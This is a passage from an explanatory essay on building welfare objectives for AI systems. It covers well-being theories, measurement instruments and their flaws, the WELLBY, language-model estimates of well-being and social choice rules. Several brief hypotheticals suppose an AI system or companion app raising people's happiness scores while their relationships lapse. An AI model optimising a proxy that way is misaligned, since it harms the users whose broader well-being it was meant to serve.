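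| Psychological well-being (Carol Ryff) | Self-acceptance, mastery of one's surroundings, good relationships, autonomy, purpose, personal growth | Perfectionism |
| Self-determination theory (Edward Deci and Richard Ryan) | Needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness to others | An objective list based on human needs |
| PERMA (Martin Seligman) | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment | Objective list |
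| Flourishing (Tyler VanderWeele) | Health, life satisfaction, meaning, character, close relationships | Objective list that includes satisfaction |

The labels are approximate. *Advances and Open Questions in the Science of Subjective Well-Being* (Diener et al., 2018) describes subjective well-being, or how people evaluate their own lives, as one facet of well-being. The "hedonism" label in the first row therefore applies only to those who treat that facet as the whole.

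The choice between these models would hardly matter for measurement if they all gave people the same scores. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) tested two of them on 517 American adults recruited online. Everyone answered questions about subjective well-being and about the five parts of PERMA. After allowing for measurement error in the individual scales, the estimated correlation between the two underlying factors was 0.98, where 1 would mean that the factors rank people identically.

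Goodman and colleagues tested whether the result would hold up. Taking the questions on happiness and positive emotion out of both models left the correlation at 0.95. A more flexible analysis, which sorted the questions into two groups based on the data, gave a correlation of 0.85, and the groups did not match the two models. The two factors also had almost the same correlations with 24 character strengths, such as gratitude and curiosity. When the researchers looked for types of people, they found only low, medium and high scorers, and no group that did well on one model and badly on the other.

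They concluded that PERMA does not measure a separate type of well-being. They did not conclude that its parts are interchangeable, because the average correlation between the separate scales was only 0.61. They also objected that nobody had justified choosing these five parts. An earlier review had found 196 facets of well-being across 99 questionnaires, which allow 2,289,653,184 different lists of five.

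Seligman (2018), in *PERMA and the building blocks of well-being*, welcomed the 0.98 correlation. He said he had never claimed to have found a new kind of well-being, only the elements of well-being. In his baseball analogy, fans' ratings of a pitcher's fast ball, curve ball and knuckle ball might together predict their overall rating almost perfectly, but a coach who concluded that the separate pitches were redundant could only tell his players to pitch well. Seligman also suspected that the correlations were too high because the same people gave all the answers. Someone in a good mood may rate their marriage and career generously, so he wanted to know what their spouse and boss thought.

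The coaching argument is a good one, and it applies to an AI assistant, which needs something more useful to recommend than being happier. But it weakens PERMA as a theory of what well-being is. Seligman once presented the five elements as things people pursue for their own sake. In 2018 he described subjective well-being as probably their "final common path" and said the finding supported the view that well-being amounts to happiness. On that view, relationships and meaning look more like causes of well-being than parts of it, and an AI system that found an easier way to make people happy would have no reason to preserve them.

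A correlation of 0.98 between the two well-being scores doesn't make either model a safe choice. It holds for people living ordinary lives, whose friendships, sense of purpose and good moods tend to come together. A companion app could lift someone's mood in the evenings while their friendships lapse, and the two scores would then start to diverge.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to rely on people's desires but correct them first. Philosophers use the term idealised preferences for what a person would want if they were well informed and had thought it through. Muehlhauser and Helm favour this approach partly because people know their own wants so poorly. In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Few men noticed,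 and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. People also have desires about their desires, as when someone wants cake but wishes she didn't.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that a superintelligent machine should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

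He describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Spread**: the result is unpredictable, because a person could develop in several directions.
- **Muddle**: the wishes contradict themselves, as with someone who would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- **Distance**: the result is hard to explain to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a far wiser Fred incomprehensible.

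The greater these are, the less the machine should do. It should also need much stronger agreement to push people towards a particular future than to stop something they would regret. In Yudkowsky's example, a person's distant future self has an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That may justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling their lives with cheesecake.

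The main objection is that idealisation may have no single endpoint. Suppose a young doctor is torn between emergency work abroad and a quiet practice near her parents. If she first spends a month with refugees, she comes to see the quiet practice as an evasion, but if she first spends a month nursing her father, she comes to see the work abroad as vanity. She eventually learns the same facts either way, but the first month affects how she interprets them, and in either case she is glad of how she turned out. "What she would want if fully informed" then has two answers, and whoever designs the procedure picks one by choosing the order of her experiences. Muehlhauser and Helm list as open problems which procedure to use, whether it leads to a unique set of values, and how far different people's values would converge.

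Yudkowsky expects some of this. Where people could develop in several directions, the machine he proposes would leave their options open, and where the result is too chaotic, it would stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. This is a sensible precaution, but the objective may then give no guidance on the very questions people disagree about.

A theory based on idealised preferences is also arguably no longer a desire theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a true desire theory can count only desires the person actually has. If the monk would want to be a gardener once informed, but doesn't want it now, making him a gardener satisfies no desire of his. A theory on which this is still good for him is an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires to identify what belongs on the list. Yudkowsky's proposal also goes well beyond defining w for each person.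 People's extrapolated wishes may concern justice or whales, so the machine would be following humanity's wishes in general, not only promoting human welfare.

His advice to human helpers seems more useful for an assistant that helps one person at a time. He thinks a friend should not extrapolate the other person's wishes beyond what that person would readily agree to once they heard it. If the person has listened to the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend should accept their answer.

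### Acting without agreement

A designer cannot wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of well-being. One option is to choose a single theory and apply it consistently, so that critics know what to attack and testers know what to look for. But a mistake in the theory would then affect every decision. A variant is to use different theories for different groups. Some philosophers think one account fits adults and another fits children, whose desires carry less authority.

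A hypothetical case makes the accounts easier to compare. A geologist named Nadia asks an assistant whether to take a job abroad. The assistant predicts two profiles for her, on scales from 0 to 10.

| | Stay at home | Go abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling | 8 | 5 |
| Fulfilment of her desires | 5 | 8 |
| Friendship | 8 | 4 |
| Achievement | 3 | 9 |

An assistant built on hedonism advises her to stay, by 8 to 5, while one built on a desire theory advises her to go, by the same margin. An assistant using an objective list that gives equal weight to feeling, friendship and achievement advises her to stay, by 6.33 to 6.00.

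The second option is to weight the theories by how likely each is to be true. With a third each, staying wins narrowly:

stay: (8 + 5 + 6.33) / 3 = 6.44

go: (5 + 8 + 6.00) / 3 = 6.33

If the designers give the desire theory a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, going wins by 6.75 to 6.08. This method prevents one doubtful theory from deciding everything, but it needs a common scale, and the theories provide no basis for deciding how many points of pleasure match one point of fulfilled desire. If the designers had scored desire fulfilment from 0 to 20, Nadia's figures would have been 10 and 16, and equal weights would have favoured going by 9.00 to 8.11, even though no one had changed their mind about any theory.

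The third option is to ask people. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot proposed this in 2014. They compiled a long list of aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. From the choices they estimated how much each aspect matters relative to the rest. Happiness and life satisfaction got high weights, and so did aspects to do with family, health, security, values and freedom. An index built this way has the form:

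w_i = b_1 × aspect_1 + b_2 × aspect_2 + ...

Here each b is a weight taken from the choices. If Nadia would give up two points of pleasant feeling for one point of achievement, achievement gets twice the weight of feeling. If she also values friendship as much as feeling, her weights are 0.25 for feeling, 0.25 for friendship and 0.5 for achievement, and going abroad wins by 6.75 to 5.50. Suppose the average person cares less about achievement, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With those weights, staying wins by 7.0 to 5.4. If feeling and friendship are weighted equally, going abroad scores higher once the weight on achievement exceeds about 0.37.

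Stated trade-offs are probably the best of the three for an assistant, because they base the weights on Nadia's own priorities and she can inspect and correct them. But they are not neutral, because using choices to set the weights is a kind of desire theory. It has the familiar problem that people choose badly when they don't know what an option is like. The choices may also reflect concern for other people. A mother who gives her family's welfare a high weight may mean that she would sacrifice her own well-being for it, and the index would count that sacrifice as a benefit to her.

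The weights also describe small changes from the lives people have now. Nadia may willingly trade friendship for achievement while she has plenty of friends. An assistant that kept making this trade at the same rate would eventually leave her with none, so it would have to ask her again about her preferences as her life changed.

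## Measuring well-being

The scores for Nadia's two futures were invented. A working assistant would need a real measure, and most of the data it could use are answers to survey questions. Close to 90 per cent of the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) now ask representative samples of their people how satisfied they are with life. The answers are useful for describing populations, but maximising them also requires knowing how much a point is worth, and whether it is worth the same to different people and at different times.

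### The main instruments

The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) divides subjective well-being into life evaluation (how people judge their lives), affect (what they feel over a short, definite period) and eudaimonia (whether they find what they do worthwhile). Common instruments cover these three in different proportions.

| Instrument | What people do | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | Picture a ladder from the worst to the best possible life for them, and say which step they are on | 0 to 10 |
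| Single life satisfaction question | Say how satisfied they are with life as a whole these days | 0 to 10 |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Agree or disagree with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal | 1 to 7 each, 5 to 35 in total |
| The UK's four national questions | Rate their life satisfaction, how worthwhile their activities are, and yesterday's happiness and anxiety | 0 to 10 each |
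| Experience sampling | Report their feelings whenever a phone prompts them during the day | Varies |
| Day reconstruction | Divide yesterday into episodes and rate their feelings in each | Usually 0 to 6 |
| VanderWeele's flourishing items | Answer two questions on each of six parts of life | 0 to 10 each, then averaged |

Experience sampling depends least on memory, but it only works with people who will tolerate the interruptions. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced day reconstruction in 2004 as a cheaper substitute. Both come close to Bentham's total, because researchers can weight each feeling by how long it lasted. Someone who rates eight hours at work as 3, an hour of commuting as 1 and seven hours at home as 5 has an average of (8 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 7 × 5) / 16 = 3.75.

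An instrument is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing has changed. Ed Diener and colleagues, who published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985, found a correlation of 0.82 between scores two months apart. Single questions are less reliable. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.59 between their two life satisfaction answers. For the balance of good and bad feelings the women reported when reconstructing their days, the correlation was 0.64.

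These figures matter more for an assistant than for a government. If life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across a population and a reliability of 0.59, the typical random error in one answer is 2 × √(1 − 0.59), or about 1.3 points, and the error in the difference between two answers is about 1.8 points. One user's move from 6 to 7 is therefore weak evidence of a real change. In a trial with 2,000 users, the error in the average change shrinks to about 0.04 points.

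Validity, or whether an instrument measures what it should, is harder to establish because nobody can observe well-being directly. Researchers instead check whether the answers relate to other things as expected. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) used answers from about 197,000 people in 22 countries to compare the two best-known single questions, life satisfaction and Cantril's ladder. It correlated each with eleven other items on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation in every country, by between 0.03 (Israel) and 0.13 (the Philippines). Its average correlation with the relationship items was 0.46, against 0.36 for the ladder, but the two were almost level on money, at 0.34 and 0.33.

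Earlier research had suggested that this is because people who answer the ladder question think mainly about money and status. The picture of a ladder cannot be the whole explanation here, because the surveyors used it to introduce the other questions too. The choice of question affects how countries compare. The annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by the ladder, and Sweden does well on it. Sweden does less well on life satisfaction, while Indonesia and the Philippines do better. All the evidence in this comparison comes from the same people answering the same survey, so Seligman's worry that a good mood lifts every answer at once applies to it.

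The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) shortens the official advice to three questions that take about a minute in all: how satisfied people are with life, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how much pain they have had on average over the past week. A survey with room for only one should ask about life satisfaction. Interviewers should ask these questions early and never straight after questions about income or health, which can influence the answers. They should also record how they asked, because people tend to give higher ratings by phone than in person, and lower ones online.

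The 2013 edition of the guidelines also had three questions about yesterday's feelings in its core set. The OECD (2025) still regards these as valid but has moved them to an optional module. Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, and only a large sample averages this out. The OECD advises surveying at least 2,000 people, and ideally 5,000. An assistant that asks a single user about yesterday has a sample of one, so it would need to ask on many different days.

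### The Global Flourishing Study

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's items are now the basis of a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. The samples are nationally representative, and the researchers intend to question the same people every year for five years.

| Part of life | What people rate |
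|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy they usually feel |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether the things they do are worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can give up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Whether they are content with them; whether they are as satisfying as they would want |
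| Financial security | How often they worry about living expenses; how often about safety, food or housing |

On the last two questions, 10 means never worrying. The overall score is the average of all twelve questions, so each part of life counts for one sixth. The researchers also publish a version without the money questions, since money may be a means to well-being rather than a part of it. Including those questions changes some countries' rankings considerably. Brazil ranks ninth of the 22 without them and fifteenth with them.

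Indonesia has the highest average on the full index (8.10) and Japan the lowest (5.89). With all countries combined, average scores rise from about 7.0 for people under 50 to about 7.4 for those over 80. Employees average 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51. People who attend religious services more than once a week average 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never go. Adults who remember abuse in childhood score 0.34 lower than others, after the researchers adjust for the other childhood factors they asked about.

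The averages hide differences between countries. Married people score higher than single people in most places but lower in India and Tanzania. An assistant that learned the worldwide pattern and recommended marriage to everyone would have no support in the Indian data and little elsewhere, because a single round of answers cannot show whether marriage helps people flourish or whether people who are already flourishing are more likely to marry.

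Later rounds should help with that. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has since joined the study and that 62 per cent of participants answered the second annual survey. The figure was 84 per cent in the United States but only 23.5 per cent in Hong Kong. If people whose lives got worse were more likely to drop out, the remaining answers will make life look better than it was. The researchers weight the data to correct for this, but the weights can only account for characteristics the survey recorded.

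### Are the steps equal?

Every average so far treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, but the answers establish only an order. If a woman said 6 last year and says 7 this year, she presumably means that her life is better, but we can't tell from her answer how much better.

Suppose the two people in group A both score 6, and the two in group B score 3 and 8. Group A has the higher mean, 6 against 5.5. Now suppose true well-being is the square of the score, so that each extra point represents a larger gain near the top of the scale. Both people in group A then have a level of 36, while those in group B have levels of 9 and 64, with a mean of 36.5. Group B now has the higher mean, although nobody has changed their answer and the four people are still in the same order.

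Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed how general this problem is. Economists often assume that each group's underlying happiness follows a bell curve, and that people report the category their level falls into. Let group A have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1, and group B a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.44. Replace each person's level h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. This stretches the top of the scale and leaves everyone in order. A group with mean μ and variance σ² then has a new mean of:

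e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The variance counts in a group's favour, and counts more as c grows. Group B overtakes group A when c is greater than:

2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²) = 0.4 / 0.44 ≈ 0.91

If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking. The ranking therefore holds for every way of stretching the scale only if the two variances are exactly equal. Dropping the assumption that happiness follows a bell curve does not solve the problem, because people who give the same answer can differ in happiness, and the data do not show how. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research, including the effects of age and national income, and reversed the standard result in each with transformations they considered plausible.

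Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued in 2020 that many of the field's main findings reverse only if people use the scale very unevenly. In the example above, raising scores to a power reverses the ranking only when the power is above about 1.9. At that power, the step from 7 to 8 is roughly twice as big as the step from 3 to 4. A designer can calculate such a threshold for any decision and judge whether steps that uneven are believable.

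In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predict what they later do. They used around 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in three countries for up to four decades. A single rating of feelings predicted later actions better than a combined set of economic and social variables did. People who rated their job, partner or neighbourhood lower were more likely to leave. The relationship was roughly linear, so each point lower on the scale went with a similar rise in departures.

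The straight-line relationship between well-being ratings and the chance of leaving a job is good evidence that the ratings carry real information. It is weaker evidence that the steps on the scale are equal, because the chance of leaving might itself rise unevenly as well-being falls, and two uneven relationships can combine into a straight line. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer have proposed also using response times. People who are far from the border between two answers tend to choose faster, so response times give some information about differences between people who gave the same answer.

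The OECD considers that the past decade of research supports using these data for policy. That seems reasonable for large and consistent differences. But a maximising system will often face choices where the averages are close and the spreads differ, as with the two groups above, and the ranking may then depend on an untested assumption. The problem doesn't arise if everyone scores at least as high under one option as under the other. Stretching the scale then can't make the other option better, provided that people use the scale in the same way in both cases.

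### Different people, different scales

Some people avoid the ends of any rating scale, and others readily choose 10. The gap of more than two points between Japan and Indonesia in average well-being scores could partly reflect these habits.

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin et al., 2023) corrects for differences in how people use rating scales. It uses calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. For example, a survey might describe a stranger's life and ask people to rate it. Differences in their ratings then reveal differences in how they use the scale.

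Suppose a survey describes two strangers whose lives rate 2 and 8 on an agreed reference scale. Ana rates them 3 and 7 and her own life 6. Ben rates them 2 and 9 and his own life 7. Ana's 6 is three quarters of the way from her lower rating to her upper one, so on the reference scale it becomes 2 + 0.75 × (8 − 2) = 6.5. Ben's 7 is five sevenths of the way, so it becomes about 6.3, which is lower than Ana's adjusted score even though his original rating was higher.

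In a sample of about 3,350 people recruited online, Benjamin and colleagues found large differences in how people used rating scales, and these were related to characteristics such as age. Correcting for these differences changed some standard findings about well-being but not others. The method assumes that people rate their own lives the same way they rate the calibration items. That assumption may fail if someone is modest about themselves but generous to strangers. Even if calibration puts Ana and Ben on a common scale, the steps of that scale may still be uneven.

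### Adaptation and shifting standards

Comparing a person with their own past avoids differences between people but raises new problems. One is hedonic adaptation, the tendency for the effect of a change to fade as people get used to it. In the classic 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 22 similar people who had not won, and 29 people whom accidents had paralysed. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the comparison group at 3.82. The accident victims averaged 2.96, nearly a point below the comparison group. Adaptation was therefore incomplete, although writers often cite the study as proof that people adapt to anything.

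Better studies have found that whether people adapt to a change in their lives depends on the change. Richard Lucas (2007) followed people in two national surveys before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was wearing off. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

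A welfare objective that doesn't account for adaptation will overvalue benefits that fade quickly. If a benefit is worth one point in the first year and halves every year after that, its total value (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...) never exceeds 2 point-years. A permanent gain of only 0.3 points adds up to more than that within seven years.

A score can also return to its old level because the person now uses the scale differently. Suppose a man with chronic back pain rates his life at 6. A year later, treatment has ended the pain and he again says 6. He may have got used to being well, so that he feels no better than before. Or he may feel much better but now compare himself with healthy friends instead of fellow patients, so that his 6 describes a better life than it did before. A system using only the two scores would rate the treatment as useless in both cases.

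Asking him about the past offers a partial check. The OECD's extended set includes a question on how satisfied people were a year ago. If the man now puts last year at 4, either his memory is wrong or his standards have changed. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2022) compared such recollections with what people had said at the time, using surveys of more than 50,000 people in Britain, Germany and France. On average, people overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people remembered too much improvement, and unhappy people remembered too much decline. Prati and Senik treat this as a memory bias, which assumes the original scores were correct. If people's standards had risen in the meantime, some of the recollections might be closer to the truth.

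### Income and happiness

Findings about income and well-being can depend heavily on how well-being is measured. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses from a daily survey of Americans. Ratings on the Cantril ladder rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income. The survey measured feelings with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had smiled or laughed a lot. These answers improved with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off.

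Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021) used experience sampling. His phone app collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who rated how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Their ratings rose with the logarithm of income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the experience-sampling data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) reports that the levelling-off occurs only among the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth. Their unhappiness eased as income rose to about $100,000 and hardly changed after that. For happier people, feelings kept improving with income, and in the happiest group the improvement sped up. The yes-or-no questions had missed this because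 most people in comfortable circumstances already answered yes, so their answers could not show how happy they were beyond being content.

An AI system that measured well-being with the 2010 questions would assign almost no value to anything that made contented people happier. One that used Killingsworth's slider would assign some, although the differences are small. In the joint analysis, typical happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. All three papers compare people who already had different incomes, so the Swedish lottery is better evidence of what would happen if a system gave someone more money.

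### The WELLBY

Governments that want to compare policies need a unit. The WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one year. To score a policy, analysts add up the difference it makes:

WELLBYs = sum over people and years of (life satisfaction with the policy − life satisfaction without it)

The UK Treasury adopted the WELLBY in *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which supplements its rules for judging public spending. The guidance recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Suppose a befriending service raises the life satisfaction of 200 lonely people by half a point for two years. It produces 200 × 0.5 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs, worth £2.6 million before any discounting of the second year. If the effect halves in the second year, the total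 falls to 150 WELLBYs and £1.95 million. Estimating how long an effect lasts can therefore matter as much as estimating its size.

The main argument for the WELLBY is that it counts a one-point gain in life satisfaction equally for rich and poor people. Traditional cost-benefit analysis values a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives more weight to rich people because they can pay more. The WELLBY also captures things with no market price, such as companionship.

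The unit is close to a ready-made welfare objective, with life satisfaction as w and a simple sum as W, but it has all the problems described in this section. It assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, that different people's points are the same size, and that a 7 means the same next year as this year. Errors in these assumptions may largely cancel out when a system compares two befriending services, but they are less likely to when it compares befriending in Leeds with irrigation in Ethiopia. The unit also can't be used to value an extra year of life until someone decides which score is no better than not existing, a question that belongs with the discussion of population size. The OECD advises governments to report the share of people scoring 4 or below as well as the average, which at least shows whether the least satisfied have been left behind as the total rises.

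### Well-being that a model infers

Surveys are slow, and assistants already hold a great deal of information about their users, so a language model could instead estimate well-being from what people write. This can work well when people write about their well-being. Kjell and colleagues (2022) asked 608 people to describe their well-being in their own words and used language models to predict their scores on standard rating scales. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.85, about as high as the reliability of the scales allows. Someone who uses an assistant to fix spreadsheets reveals much less about how their life is going than these participants, who were asked about it directly.

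In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) instead tested predictions based on personal facts. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B the profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, including income, health, employment and country of residence, and had the models predict each person's life satisfaction. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression fitted to part of the survey and tested on the rest.

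Newer and larger models may do better than these four, which were modest even for 2025. But better models may not remove the kind of error the regression makes, because people with the same income, health and job differ in how satisfied they are. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that losing a job or getting married typically shifts life satisfaction by about 0.4 points. Even the regression's average error is more than three times that, so a guess from a profile would miss most of the changes an assistant might hope to make.

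The models also made systematic mistakes. They gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people felt they had. Most gave too much weight to education, which has little connection with life satisfaction once income and health are taken into account. They also barely distinguished between countries, although the profiles named the country. After allowing for individual circumstances, the real differences from the United States ranged from 2.1 points lower to 1.0 higher, but the models mostly estimated differences of no more than half a point. They missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and made Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe look only slightly below average. Errors were larger in poorer countries with less internet access, where extra income also makes more difference than the models assumed.

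Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were following associations between words. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research in which one invented experience, such as listening to unicorn voices, went with high life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, went with low. They then asked about five new experiences whose wording fell between the two. Three of the models gave estimates that fell smoothly from high to low, while Claude's hardly changed. The researchers take this as a sign of shallow generalisation, but it is only weak evidence against the models, since a person with no other information might also guess by resemblance. The errors on real countries are more worrying. Giving a model research findings from countries it knew little about reduced these errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

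The OECD rules out proxy answers in surveys, so a husband may not answer for his wife. A model's estimate of her well-being is also a proxy answer, made without a husband's firsthand knowledge of her. It might still help decide when to ask her how she is, as long as her own answer then replaces the estimate. The errors in the 2025 study were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, so a system that relied on estimates would be least accurate about the people who most needed its help.

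## Comparing people and combining their well-being

Even with a good measure of each person's well-being, a system still needs the function W to combine everyone's levels into one score. Suppose a council's planning system must choose between three plans for a street with four residents. It predicts each resident's well-being under each plan on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Ines | Jon | Kim | Leo |
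|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Choosing A over B raises three people's scores by 3 points each and lowers Leo's by 5. The system can weigh those gains against that loss only if a point represents the same amount of well-being for Leo as for Ines.

### Rankings alone

On the most cautious view, the numbers show only how each person ranks the plans. Ines, Jon and Kim rank them A, C, B, and Leo ranks them B, C, A. A majority vote chooses A. It would still choose A if A were worth only 8.1 to the first three, because votes don't record how much anyone gains or loses.

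Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. One voter ranks three options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another.

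The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting methods cannot fully solve the problem. When there are more than two options, no procedure for turning people's rankings into a social ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
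- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Most familiar voting methods break the last condition, which Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a Borda count with four options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options X, Y, Z, V and two others rank them Y, X, Z, V. Y beats X by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves Y to the bottom, Y drops to 9 points and X wins, although no voter has changed their preference between X and Y. A system that counted preferences this way would give people a reason to misreport them.

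### What can be compared

Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the framework by assigning each person a number for their welfare under each option and asking which comparisons between these numbers are meaningful. If two sets of numbers differ only in scale, as measurements in inches and centimetres do, a rule for combining people's welfare must rank the options the same way for both.

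Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when each person's scale shows exactly how much they gain or lose, as long as nothing links one person's scale to another's. Comparing well-being between people avoids the impossibility, and the kind of comparison determines which rules for combining well-being are possible. The table draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and on *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers whose systems allocate electricity, water or road space.

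| What people's numbers allow | A statement that makes sense | Rules this permits |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison between people | Leo prefers B to C | Only dictatorship |
| The same, plus a fixed fallback outcome | Leo's gain over the fallback is twice as large under B as under C | Nash product of gains |
| Comparing levels | Leo is worse off under A than Ines | Maximin, leximin |
| Comparing differences | Leo loses more than Ines gains when A replaces B | Sum, with or without weights |
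| Comparing levels and differences | Both of the last two | All the rules in the last two rows, and the average with a penalty for inequality |
| Comparing ratios, with a shared zero | Ines's level is nine times Leo's | All the rules in the last three rows, and prioritarian sums |

Comparing levels is also enough to rank outcomes by the best-off person alone, or by the person in the middle, so it doesn't by itself require a focus on the worst-off. Hall and colleagues move from level comparisons to maximin by adding a principle of equity, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse if it leaves their order unchanged.

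Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, when levels and differences are both comparable, leximin and the sum are the only rules that meet four attractive conditions, apart from different ways of breaking ties in the sum. The rule must treat everyone alike. It must count any gain that harms nobody as an improvement. It must not always follow the preference of the person who will be best off whichever option is chosen. Its ranking must not depend on people who are indifferent between all the options. Among the rules in between, a prioritarian sum also needs a meaningful zero, and a penalty for inequality breaks the last condition, because the levels of people with nothing at stake help to determine how unequal each outcome is.

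Which comparisons we can make also depends on the account of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that comparisons are harder to justify if well-being is a feeling that only the person having it can experience than if it consists of objective goods. For example, it is easier to compare how many friends Leo and Ines have than how much pleasure they feel.

In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004), Blackorby and Bossert regard this richer information as the most promising way to escape Arrow's conclusion. The economist Kevin Roberts adds that comparisons may be missing only because the available data are limited, in which case researchers can try to estimate them. The calibration questions in the previous section are one such attempt.

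### The formulas

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's well-being:

W = w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n

The isoelastic family reduces the importance of gains at higher levels:

W = sum over people of w_i^(1−e) / (1−e)

The designer chooses e, which is zero or more and measures aversion to inequality. At e = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At e = 1 it would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of w_i replaces the fraction. A small gain to someone at level w is weighted by w^(−e). With e = 1, such a gain counts three times as much for a person at 3 as for a person at 9, and with e = 2 it counts nine times as much. Every rule with e above zero is prioritarian.

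The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the levels instead:

W = w_1 × w_2 × ... × w_n

Multiplying people's well-being together ranks options in the same order as the isoelastic rule with e = 1, because that rule adds the logarithms of each person's well-being, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Maximin scores each option by its lowest level. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest levels, then the third-lowest, and so on. If a fourth plan put Leo at 6 and everyone else at 7, it would tie with B under maximin but rank above B under leximin. As e increases without limit, the isoelastic rules approach leximin.

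| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (e = 0) | **28** | 24 | 26 |
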